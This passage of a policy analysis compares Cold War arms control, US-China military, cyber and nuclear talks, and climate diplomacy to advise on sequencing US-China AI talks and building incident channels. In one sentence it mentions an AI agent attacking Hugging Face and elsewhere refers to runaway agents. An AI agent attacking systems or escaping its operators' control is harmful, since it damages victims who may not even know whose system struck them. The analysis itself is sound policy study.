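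In *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Nixon (1971) read out a joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments would concentrate that year on a treaty limiting missile defences, and "together with" that treaty they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing for Nixon the following year, explains why each government could accept this arrangement.

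| | Moscow's position | Washington's position | Compromise of 20 May 1971 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile defences | Settle them separately and first | No treaty without offensive limits | A full treaty, with most of the negotiators' effort |
| Long-range offensive missiles | Leave them for later | Make at least a start now | Limited measures at the same time, with fuller limits later |
| American bombers near the Soviet Union | Count them if the talks cover offensive weapons | Leave them out | Left out, since the first offensive limits would be partial |

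The compromise therefore put neither subject strictly first. Moscow got priority for missile defences, but Washington made sure the treaty on them would not take effect while offensive missiles had no limits at all. Moscow could drop its demand about the bombers and raise it again in the next round, because the offensive limits would be temporary.

The announcement settled the order of topics but few details, and the talks deadlocked again over how many sites each side could defend and whether to include missiles on submarines. In March 1972 Washington linked the two questions, offering some flexibility on defences if Moscow accepted submarine limits. Many American officials doubted this would work, but the next month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed terms close to the American position on both.

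Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The freeze did not cover bombers, where the Americans were ahead.

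Washington also tried to keep a partial deal from becoming permanent. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They missed that deadline. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second agreement, SALT II, in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified it. Washington still stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, when it left to build missile defences. A threat to abandon a useful agreement is hard to carry out, and Moscow may have guessed this in 1972.

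The offensive limits also did not cover the most important new technology, missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States successfully tested these missiles during the year lost to the Czechoslovak crisis. It was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union and was reluctant to give up the advantage. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) uses declassified papers to show that Kissinger told Nixon in 1969 that a ban might weaken America's ability to strike back. The 1972 agreements limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999, John Ashcroft, a critic of the ABM Treaty, said that offensive warheads had increased by over 400 per cent since the treaty took effect.

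According to De Tar's *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, the ABM Treaty's drafters thought that limiting defences would help to limit offensive weapons too. If neither country could shoot down many missiles, neither would need as many to get through. A substantive link like this should favour spillover from one issue to the other, but Garthoff concludes that the treaty did not have the hoped-for effect because multiple warheads remained unrestricted.

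Missile defence was also an easier subject than it looked. Both governments doubted that the available systems were worth their cost. The American programme survived in the Senate in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and Burr thinks the momentum towards strict limits was irresistible by mid-1971. Kissinger had used the programme as leverage, but Congress was already reducing its value in the negotiations. By contrast, members of Congress are trying to make chip controls harder to trade away.

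### Accidents and collisions, 1971 and 1972

American and Soviet officials made several smaller agreements while their colleagues argued about missiles. On 30 September 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and they agreed to add satellite connections to the hotline. A special working group from the strategic arms delegations had negotiated the hotline upgrade, according to the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984).

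American and Soviet navy ships followed each other closely, sometimes aimed guns or missiles at each other and occasionally collided. On 25 May 1972, during the Moscow summit, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks on each other. Naval officers would meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or keep either one out of any sea.

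These agreements came too late to break the deadlock in the main talks. The accident agreement came four months after the compromise of 20 May, and the naval agreement came one day before the missile agreements. The main talks probably did more to help these agreements than the reverse, since the talks brought together the officials who improved the hotline and gave both leaders a summit at which to sign agreements. In May 1972 Smith also proposed that the commission created to oversee the missile agreements should handle questions about the accident agreement, and his Soviet counterpart provisionally accepted.

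The smaller agreements were unusually durable. The naval officers kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, while SALT II was stalled in the Senate. Washington and Moscow upgraded the hotline again in July 1984, about eight months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on medium-range missiles. Navies had their own reasons to avoid collisions, and the agreements didn't require either government to say that it trusted the other.

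This record supports opening an incident channel early, as Elmgren and Koh recommend for AI, and without waiting for agreement on anything else. But it offers almost no evidence that exchanging warnings makes governments more willing to limit what they build.

The navies could also argue about the facts of a particular encounter, because a captain who sees a foreign destroyer 50 metres away knows whose ship it is. AI officials would lack this advantage, because the victims of an AI agent may not know for days which company's system attacked them, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

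### Reykjavik and the missiles in Europe, 1986 to 1991

On 11 and 12 October 1986, President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to the biggest package deal in the history of arms control. Both countries would have halved their strategic weapons in five years, eliminated at least their long-range missiles in the next five, and removed all their medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep research on space-based defences inside the laboratory.

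Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit because he thought it would cripple his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to stop nuclear missiles partly with weapons in space. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he suggested settling most of the deal and leaving the dispute over research for a later meeting in Washington. Gorbachev replied that without that point "there was no package". He reasonably feared that the Soviet Union might end up defenceless if it gave up its missiles while the United States developed a shield. The two leaders went home without an agreement.

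Gorbachev changed course four months later. In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans visiting Moscow, including Kissinger, told Soviet officials that the package could not succeed. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, then argued in a memorandum, since declassified, that Moscow should "untie" the package (National Security Archive, 2019). His reasons were mostly political. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Moscow was also about to resume nuclear tests, which would hurt its image in Europe.

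The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, agreed on 26 February. Two days later a Soviet negotiator handed over a statement that appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987). In it, the Soviets proposed a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe "without delay", but made cuts in strategic weapons depend on keeping weapons out of space. They also claimed that the missile agreement was "effectively" ready because the two leaders had worked out the terms in Reykjavik. Negotiating the failed package had therefore helped prepare the separate treaty.

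Besides separation, a deal required Gorbachev to give up missiles in Asia that he had wanted to keep and to include shorter-range ones. The shorter-range missiles included 239 modern Okas, which Soviet officials said had a range of only 400 kilometres. He also surprised the Americans by accepting much more intrusive inspections than Moscow had ever allowed. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, about nine months after the Politburo's decision.

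Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This imbalance suggests that the choice of topic mattered less than Gorbachev's view of Soviet interests. He told an interviewer that his government had concluded that deploying medium-range missiles in Europe was a mistake, because it allowed the United States to install Pershing missiles there (Gorbachev Foundation, 2012). American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in minutes, so Moscow gained a good deal from the treaty despite giving up more missiles.

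Gorbachev wanted to sign the treaty on strategic weapons in 1988, while Reagan was still president, but its link to space weapons delayed it. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that Moscow would sign even if the two sides had not finished an agreement on space (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*). The Americans could also have blocked progress by linking the issues. Richard Burt, who led their delegation under President George H. W. Bush, warned that demanding an explicit right to test weapons in orbit would amount to "reverse linkage" (*Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*).

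Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991, more than three and a half years after the INF Treaty. They never reached the agreement on space.

This is the strongest evidence for the view that one success helps produce another. The later treaty could draw on the inspection methods of the earlier one, and Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Soviet openness to inspection had become a symbol of new trust. But Gorbachev also ended the war in Afghanistan and allowed communist governments in Eastern Europe to fall in those years. It's hard to know how much the earlier treaty added to the trust those decisions created.

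### What the five cases support

| | Taken first | Put off | What happened to the postponed issue | What else explains the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 | The hotline, then a ban on tests except underground | Underground tests | Comprehensive ban signed in 1996, after 33 years, and still not in force | The Cuban crisis, public fear of fallout, no need for inspectors |
| 1972, biological weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Treaty in 1993, after 21 years | Little military demand for biological weapons |
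| 1972, strategic arms | Missile defences, with temporary limits on offensive missiles | Lasting limits on offensive weapons | SALT II in 1979, never ratified; START in 1991, after 19 years | Doubts that defences worked, near-equality in missiles |
| 1971 and 1972, accidents | Warnings and naval rules, alongside the main talks | Nothing | Does not apply | Both sides wanted to avoid accidents, and a summit was near |
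| 1987 | Medium-range missiles | Strategic and space weapons | START in 1991, after more than three and a half years; no agreement on space | Gorbachev's concessions and the end of the Cold War |

The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the later treaties much better than the order in which governments had taken up the subjects. START, the chemical convention and the comprehensive test ban all came between 1991 and 1996. If an early agreement gradually led to harder ones, issues postponed earlier should tend to be settled earlier, but governments had put off the test ban in 1963, before the other two issues, and it was settled last.

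The cases support separating an issue when the two sides are close to agreement on it and something else is holding it back. Once negotiators left underground tests out of the talks, they ended years of deadlock and agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks. Talks on medium-range missiles also moved quickly once Gorbachev stopped tying them to space weapons. In both cases, negotiators had already discussed the subject for years and knew roughly what a deal would contain. American and Chinese officials have done little of that work on pathogens or autonomous weapons, so separating either issue would not produce a treaty as quickly.

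Medium-range missiles were also a contested topic that both militaries cared about, unlike what people usually call an easy first topic. They were suitable because each government could accept the deal without getting its way on anything else. By that standard, a topic's place on the list of shared risks matters less than whether Washington and Beijing would both sign an agreement on it while the chip controls stayed in force.

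The very large package deal attempted at Reykjavik failed, but the much smaller one of 1971 worked. In the 1971 deal, Washington and Moscow each gave way on the order of topics, limited the offensive part to five years and left the most difficult weapons for later. A similar deal on AI might combine a permanent agreement on incident warnings with a one-year pause in new chip restrictions. Beijing would get something in return for cooperating, and Washington would keep its existing controls.

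### Failed attempts and missing comparisons

All five cases ended in at least one signed agreement, which is why people still study them. A fair test would also include talks and proposals that failed. In the early Cold War, the two sides proposed general disarmament without reaching agreement. In 1964 the United States suggested a freeze on strategic weapons, but Soviet forces kept growing. In March 1977 Carter set aside the terms Ford had agreed with Brezhnev and asked for deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected.

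These examples make ambitious openings look worse than small ones. But small openings that led to nothing are much harder to find, because few people write histories of technical meetings that nobody followed up. The known successes may therefore make starting small look more useful than it is. Fearon's point about enforcement suggests another bias, since governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to be able to enforce.

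The five cases are not independent either. The same two governments took part in all of them, and a few people took part in several. A single change, such as Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, affected several negotiations at once. Nobody can test what would have happened if Kennedy had held out for a complete test ban in 1963, so any claim about what another order would have achieved is a guess.

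### How AI differs from missiles

The Soviet Union entered the strategic arms talks when it had nearly caught up with the United States. According to Garthoff, it had stalled while it was behind, presumably because a limit would have kept it there. China is behind in AI, and Bessent has said that talks are possible because the United States is ahead. The Soviet precedent suggests that Beijing might discuss accidents now but avoid limits on its most capable systems until it has caught up. If China did catch up, Washington would have more reason to want limits.

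Arms controllers could also count missiles, as Kissinger and Allison noted. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites to photograph the silos and forbade either side to interfere with those satellites, but the satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The difficulty of checking military AI shows that most AI is more like the warheads than the silos. Governments could perhaps count large data centres, but not the copies of an open-weight model.

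Governments also owned all the missiles. When Brezhnev agreed to stop digging silos, he could order the army to stop. American and Chinese leaders would have to impose any agreement on AI through rules for private companies. A treaty on military AI would be more like the Soviet-American treaties than a treaty on biological misuse would be, since armed forces already take orders from the officials who would sign it.

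AI also changes much faster. The first strategic arms talks lasted two and a half years, long enough now for several generations of models. The United States tested multiple warheads during the delay of about a year before those talks opened, and the two countries didn't sign a treaty limiting them until 1979. Autonomous weapons could likewise develop well before any treaty limits them if Washington and Beijing put off discussing them until trust has grown, since the Pentagon is already planning a command around them.

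## What earlier US-China military, cyber and nuclear talks show

The United States and China have a shorter record of talks than the United States and the Soviet Union had, but it is a better guide to how AI talks might go, because the governments are the same and Taiwan is still their worst dispute. Their officials have discussed accidents at sea and in the air since 1998 and hacking since 2013. They have held one formal meeting on nuclear arms in the past seven years.

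### Accidents at sea and in the air

On 19 January 1998 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, better known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up annual meetings of two or three days, where delegations led by an admiral or general discuss subjects such as how ships should communicate when they meet. Working groups of specialists can study particular questions, and the two sides can agree to a special meeting about an urgent concern. Both sides must agree on every agenda item, and either can leave the agreement on three months' notice.

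The agreement covers only meetings. It doesn't limit how close a fighter may fly to another aircraft or require either side to warn the other after an accident. The Soviet-American naval agreement of 1972 was stricter, since it required captains to keep their distance and stop simulating attacks.

Three years later, on 1 April 2001, an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The US ambassador immediately asked for a meeting at the Chinese foreign ministry, but it was a Sunday morning and there was "no one home", as a diplomat recalled in an ADST oral history. Most senior leaders had gone out of town to plant trees for Arbor Day.

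The 1998 maritime agreement was of little use in those first days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), the apparent turning point was a letter on 4 April from the secretary of state, Colin Powell, to a Chinese vice premier. The next day, the Pentagon suggested that the agreement might provide a basis for discussing the collision. By then the two governments were arguing in public about which plane had turned into the other, even though both knew whose aircraft were involved.

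The channel survived the crisis. Officers held a special meeting in Guam that September, and the annual meeting went ahead in Shanghai in April 2002. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) described the atmosphere in Shanghai as "professional and cooperative". But the Shanghai meeting was only the third annual meeting in more than four years, so the two sides had not kept to their own timetable.

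The two militaries later met more often. By 2015 the American military was calling the talks "bi-annual", according to U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015). They held a session in December 2021, but China suspended the talks in August 2022 over the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. The talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024. The two militaries have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

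The latest military maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. They opened two days after Washington tightened its chip rules, but the Chinese navy still hosted the Americans and agreed with them on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The round of AI talks due that month remained unconfirmed.

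Regular meetings have not settled the main dispute, which is over continuing US reconnaissance flights along China's coast. President Jiang Zemin demanded an end to the flights two days after the 2001 collision. China again objected to "close-in reconnaissance" at the maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026). The nearest thing to spillover is a set of rules for safe encounters between ships, which the two defence ministries agreed in 2014, 16 years after they promised to meet. They now review the use of these rules every year, but the rules do not address the reconnaissance dispute.

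Godek and Elmgren nevertheless take the agreement as a model for AI. They would also use the existing defence channels to discuss military AI that operates in the physical world, such as drones. This is sensible, because officers who already discuss how close two planes may fly could also discuss what happens when one of them has no pilot. But Godek and Elmgren want appointed representatives to lead their AI dialogue, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a series of cabinet-level meetings that ended in 2016. The maritime talks have a much lower profile. An American major general and an assistant to the Chinese navy's chief of staff led them in November 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. More senior leaders could settle more, but a government that wanted to protest about something else would also have more reason to cancel their meetings.

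### Hacking and the agreement of 2015

US and Chinese diplomats led a working group on cyber issues that first met in July 2013. On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse, and China suspended the group.

President Barack Obama then increased the pressure on China. In April 2015 he authorised sanctions on foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking, and in late August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset" about the hacking. China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

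On 25 September Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. According to The Cipher Brief, it shocked observers, partly because Beijing had never formally acknowledged carrying out cyber operations.

Commercial hacking was highly contested, since Chinese companies gained from the stolen secrets and American companies lost. The two governments' cyber working group had been inactive for 16 months, so they reached the agreement without first settling easier cyber questions. They took up easier work afterwards, in regular talks on cybercrime that the presidents set up, and officials had completed a second round by June 2016. China sent senior officials to that round even though the US homeland security secretary had pulled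 out because of a mass shooting in Orlando, according to Fortune (2016).

Three things made the contested issue easier to settle than it looked. Washington said it did not steal secrets for American companies, so it gave up nothing by promising not to. Beijing could make the same promise without admitting to ever having done so. Obama had prepared the sanctions but not imposed them, so Xi could avoid them by agreeing. American chip controls offer less leverage of this kind because most are already in force.

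### Whether the agreement reduced hacking

The best public figures come from the security company FireEye, which studied 72 groups it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 computer network break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Researchers recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

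Much of this decline came before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain it. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Another sharp drop, which NDTV reported was the steepest part of the decline, came in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

| Date | Talks and American pressure | Break-ins |
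| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2013 | The cyber working group first meets | High |
| May 2014 | Indictment of five officers; China suspends the group | More than 70 recorded in April |
| Mid-2014 to spring 2015 | No working group; Obama authorises sanctions in April 2015 | Falling |
| Summer 2015 | Reports that sanctions are coming | Falling sharply |
| September 2015 | The presidents reach their agreement | Already low |
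| May 2016 | The new cybercrime talks are under way | Fewer than five |

Hacking therefore fell mostly while the working group was suspended. This timing counts against the view that a channel must come before restraint, but it does not prove that the indictment worked. Xi was also centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for themselves, some of whom may have been hacking for private profit. Lawfare interpreted FireEye as giving these reforms the most weight. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Fortune that public exposure, the indictment and the threat of sanctions had "all contributed".

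FireEye's figures cover only the networks it could see through its customers and products, and they count all break-ins, not just the commercial theft that the presidents had renounced. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some were interested in navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. The Council on Foreign Relations said Chinese hackers might have become harder to detect or moved to other targets, and cited a company's finding that Chinese attacks on Russian defence, nuclear and aviation organisations had nearly tripled in early 2016.

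At the time, an American official told Fortune that officials were "still doing an assessment" of whether China was complying. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the charge. The alleged hacking began around 2006, before the commitment, but American prosecutors said it continued into 2018.

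The agreement was probably worth making even if it held for only two or three years. It gave both governments a clear distinction between commercial theft and other spying, and China accepted the same distinction with Britain a month later and with the other members of the Group of 20 that November. Washington gave up very little in return. But the threat of economic penalties, which had helped to produce the agreement, weakened with time. By late 2018 the United States had already put tariffs on a large share of Chinese imports, so Beijing had less to gain by keeping a promise it had made to avoid such penalties.

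The closest parallel in AI is the American accusation that Chinese companies copy models through distillation. Washington could threaten sanctions and offer to hold them back in return for a narrow promise, as Obama did. American developers could watch for mass querying of their models, much as FireEye watched networks. But the threat alone might end the AI dialogue, as the 2014 indictment ended the working group. Chinese officials would then have no channel for reporting a runaway agent.

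### Nuclear arms, 2023 to 2026

On 6 November 2023, about a week before Biden and Xi met in California, American and Chinese officials held their first formal nuclear arms control talks in almost five years, but they never held a second round. One US aim was to avoid "an unconstrained arms race", according to a VOA editorial setting out the US government's view.

On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on new consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. The largest was $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Washington replied that linking arms control talks to the arms sales made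 an arms race more likely. According to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024), a US spokesperson accused China of following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, thought that the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks might have mattered as well as the arms sales. If China expected little from a second round, it would have lost almost nothing by cancelling it in protest. The United States has about 5,000 nuclear warheads and China about 600, and Chinese officials regularly cite this gap when they refuse to discuss limits. The Soviet Union also put off talks on strategic weapons in the 1960s until it was catching up with the United States.

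The formal talks had not resumed by December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still gives November 2023 as the date of the last US-China meeting on nuclear arms control. There has been some quieter contact:

- In February 2026, an American official said that a US delegation would meet a Chinese one in Geneva to discuss a possible multilateral treaty. It was unclear whether this would be a formal negotiation, according to Reuters' *Official* (2026), and China's disarmament ambassador had said that month that his country would not join one at this stage.
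- Officials also talked on the sidelines of meetings of the five nuclear powers that are permanent members of the UN Security Council. One subject was an American allegation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020, which China denies.
- In October, CNN reported in a story that Scripps News published as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the two sides had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, and that the idea had come from China. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).
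- The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised on 19 November has no deadline or format, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

Xi's published remarks in November did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. That might mean China's position is changing, but he may simply have left the condition out. Trump told Fox News the same day that when he asked the Chinese for restraint, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

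### What made channels last or break

Events outside the talks caused most of the disruption. Disputes over Taiwan interrupted the maritime talks in 2022 and the nuclear talks in 2024. The cyber group, by contrast, broke down over a US action on the subject it was discussing.

How much a dispute disrupted talks depended partly on their subject. China stopped the nuclear talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, but its officers still met the Americans in Qingdao that November for the maritime talks. China has a direct interest in avoiding another collision, while the main risk it faces from talks on nuclear limits is a slower build-up. This fits the view that Washington and Beijing can more easily keep talking about accidents than about limits on what either may build. An exchange about runaway AI agents would be more like the maritime talks, and a negotiation over autonomous weapons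 would be more like the nuclear ones.

Senior leaders were better at reaching agreements than at keeping channels open. In 2001 the officers who ran the maritime talks could not free the crew, and in 2015 the cyber promise came from the presidents. The cyber agreement and the only recent nuclear round both took place around the time of a meeting between leaders, who wanted results to announce. The maritime talks resumed less than five months after Biden and Xi agreed in California to restore military contacts. Officials who want an AI channel would therefore do well to have the details ready before the Miami summit in December, because another chance may not come for months.

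### Whether narrow scope and regular meetings help

The maritime talks give some support to Godek and Elmgren's claim that narrow, regular talks last. They have the narrowest subject and the longest record, and they have survived the 2001 collision, the 2024 arms sales and the 2026 chip dispute. But China cancelled them in August 2022, when they were just as narrow. The two militaries' telephone link had an even narrower purpose. China never formally suspended it, but Elmgren and Koh report that it became effectively unusable after Beijing cancelled the related talks.

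The effect of regular meetings is also hard to separate from that of a shared interest. The two militaries may meet regularly because both want to avoid collisions. If so, a fixed schedule would do little to help talks on a subject that only one side cared about. The cyber group and the nuclear talks can't be used to separate the two effects, because neither lasted long enough to become routine.

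A standing agreement seems to help more with restarting talks than with preventing a suspension. When the officers returned to Honolulu in 2024, they already had a text, an agreed purpose and a list of who should attend. Officials who wanted to resume the nuclear talks would have to negotiate most of this again. An AI agreement could copy two terms from the 1998 agreement: a side that can't take part must notify the other in writing, and the agreement stays in force until one side gives notice to end it. Specialists could then meet again after a cancelled meeting without either president having to approve a new dialogue.

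Elmgren and Koh's other safeguard, putting the channel in civilian agencies, looks weaker given this record. Diplomats ran both the cyber working group and the nuclear talks, and China suspended both. In August 2022 Beijing suspended civilian contacts as well as military ones. Civilian control would also do little to protect the AI talks if Washington sanctioned a Chinese AI company for copying American models, because those talks would be the obvious ones for Beijing to suspend.

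## What US-China climate cooperation shows

The United States and China have cooperated more on climate change than on any other shared danger. Between 2013 and 2023 they reached a series of climate agreements while they argued over hacking, trade and Taiwan. Those agreements are a test of two claims behind the advice to start AI talks with shared risks. The first is that governments can keep their work on a shared danger separate from their rivalry. The second is that this work improves the rest of their relationship, an effect known as spillover.

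### Refrigerants, 2013

Obama and Xi began with a narrow subject. On 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, they agreed to help phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals that cool refrigerators and air conditioners but trap a lot of heat if they escape. A global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, roughly two years of global emissions at the time, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together* (2013). The two countries would use the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that had already phased out several chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

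Even this subject had winners and losers. Hart (2013) explains in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* that China's state-owned chemical companies had invested heavily in HFCs. The main producers of replacements were DuPont and Honeywell of the United States and Daikin of Japan, so a phase-down would at first take business from Chinese companies and give some of it to American ones. The Chinese companies lobbied against it, and China helped block a proposal that the United States, Canada and Mexico had made every year since 2009.

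Hart attributes China's change of position largely to changes inside China. Several of its export markets were considering their own limits on HFCs, which gave Chinese makers of air conditioners a reason to prefer one international rule. China's economic planning commission had also begun to regulate HFCs as greenhouse gases. It could stand up to the chemical industry, unlike the environment ministry, which led China's delegations to the Montreal Protocol. The presidents' text kept HFCs within the accounting rules of the UN climate treaty, and Hart thinks the commission would not have supported the agreement otherwise. If American officials want China to screen DNA orders, their success may likewise depend heavily on which Chinese ministry gets the job.

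The members of the Montreal Protocol adopted a worldwide phase-down, the Kigali Amendment, in October 2016. Reaching it took more than three years after Sunnylands, even though the negotiators had a treaty to amend and a fund to help poorer countries comply.

### The joint announcement of November 2014

Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The targets below come from the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014). The reasons come mainly from the White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, and the recent trends from Boise State Public Radio's *China and the U.S. are still the biggest polluters* (2026).

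| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26% to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025 | Stop carbon dioxide emissions from rising by around 2030, and get about 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by then |
| What the government wanted for itself | Momentum for a global agreement, better public health, savings for consumers | Cleaner air, economic reform, new energy industries |
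| Result by late 2026 | Missed: emissions were only about a fifth below the 2005 level in 2024, and they rose in 2025 | Emissions have been flat or falling for two and a half years, so the peak may have passed |

Each government promised mostly what it already wanted to do. The United States said in its fact sheet that it could achieve its target under existing law. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015) lists an interview in which Xie Zhenhua, China's top climate official, presented the Chinese targets as a way to promote reform at home.

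The announcement still met opposition in Washington. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, called it an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Obama could ignore him because the target did not need a vote in Congress, but for the same reason a later president could drop it. An understanding between Trump and Xi on AI would have the same weakness.

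The announcement helped prepare the Paris Agreement of December 2015 by getting around an old dispute over which countries had to act. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts only from developed countries, and the United States never ratified it. In Beijing, the United States and China, the largest developed and developing emitters, both made promises, but different ones. Kelly Sims Gallagher, an American negotiator, recalls in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Kelly Sims Gallagher US China Climate Action After Paris Agreement* that the negotiators often returned to the principle that each country should determine its own commitment. The Paris Agreement applied this principle to every country and used the announcement's wording that countries' responsibilities would differ "in light of different national circumstances".

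Todd Stern, then the US climate envoy, calls the announcement the most important event leading up to the Paris talks. He says in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)* that it persuaded other governments an agreement was possible, and that over 180 countries had put forward targets by the time the talks began. Stern is not neutral, because he negotiated the announcement. But Jairam Ramesh, a former Indian environment minister, also thought it had changed the talks, according to Climate Home News' *Stern discipline*.

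### Kerry, Wang and the oasis, 2021

Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and Biden brought it back three months later. By then, relations with China were much worse than in 2014. The Biden administration hoped to keep climate separate from disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of Covid-19, according to The Canberra Times' *China warns on US climate cooperation*. Stanway's *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* reports that John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, told Chinese leaders in September 2021 that climate was "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon".

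Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told Kerry by video that climate work "cannot be separated from the wider environment of China-US relations", according to BusinessWorld. He said the Americans saw climate cooperation as an "oasis", but that the desert around it could soon swallow it. He also urged Washington to stop treating China as a threat and said the next move was up to Washington, CGTN (2021) reported. Chinese scholars now say much the same about AI and chip controls.

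Even so, ten weeks after Wang's warning, the two governments issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow on 10 November 2021. They promised to do more on climate during the 2020s and to set up a working group. Kerry had worked hard for this. Asia Society counted three visits to China and more than 20 virtual meetings with his Chinese counterpart, at a time when few other senior American officials went there.

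Washington kept its tariffs and its sanctions on Chinese officials throughout, so Beijing did not insist on a general improvement in relations first. But the United States had met one of Beijing's demands in late September, when it dropped its request that Canada extradite Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. It's hard to tell whether her return to China helped, or whether China would have wanted a success in Glasgow anyway.

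### The suspensions of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days after she left, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

China cancelled three military channels:

- talks between theatre commanders, who are in charge of forces in a region
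- talks on defence policy
- the maritime safety meetings

It suspended five civilian ones:

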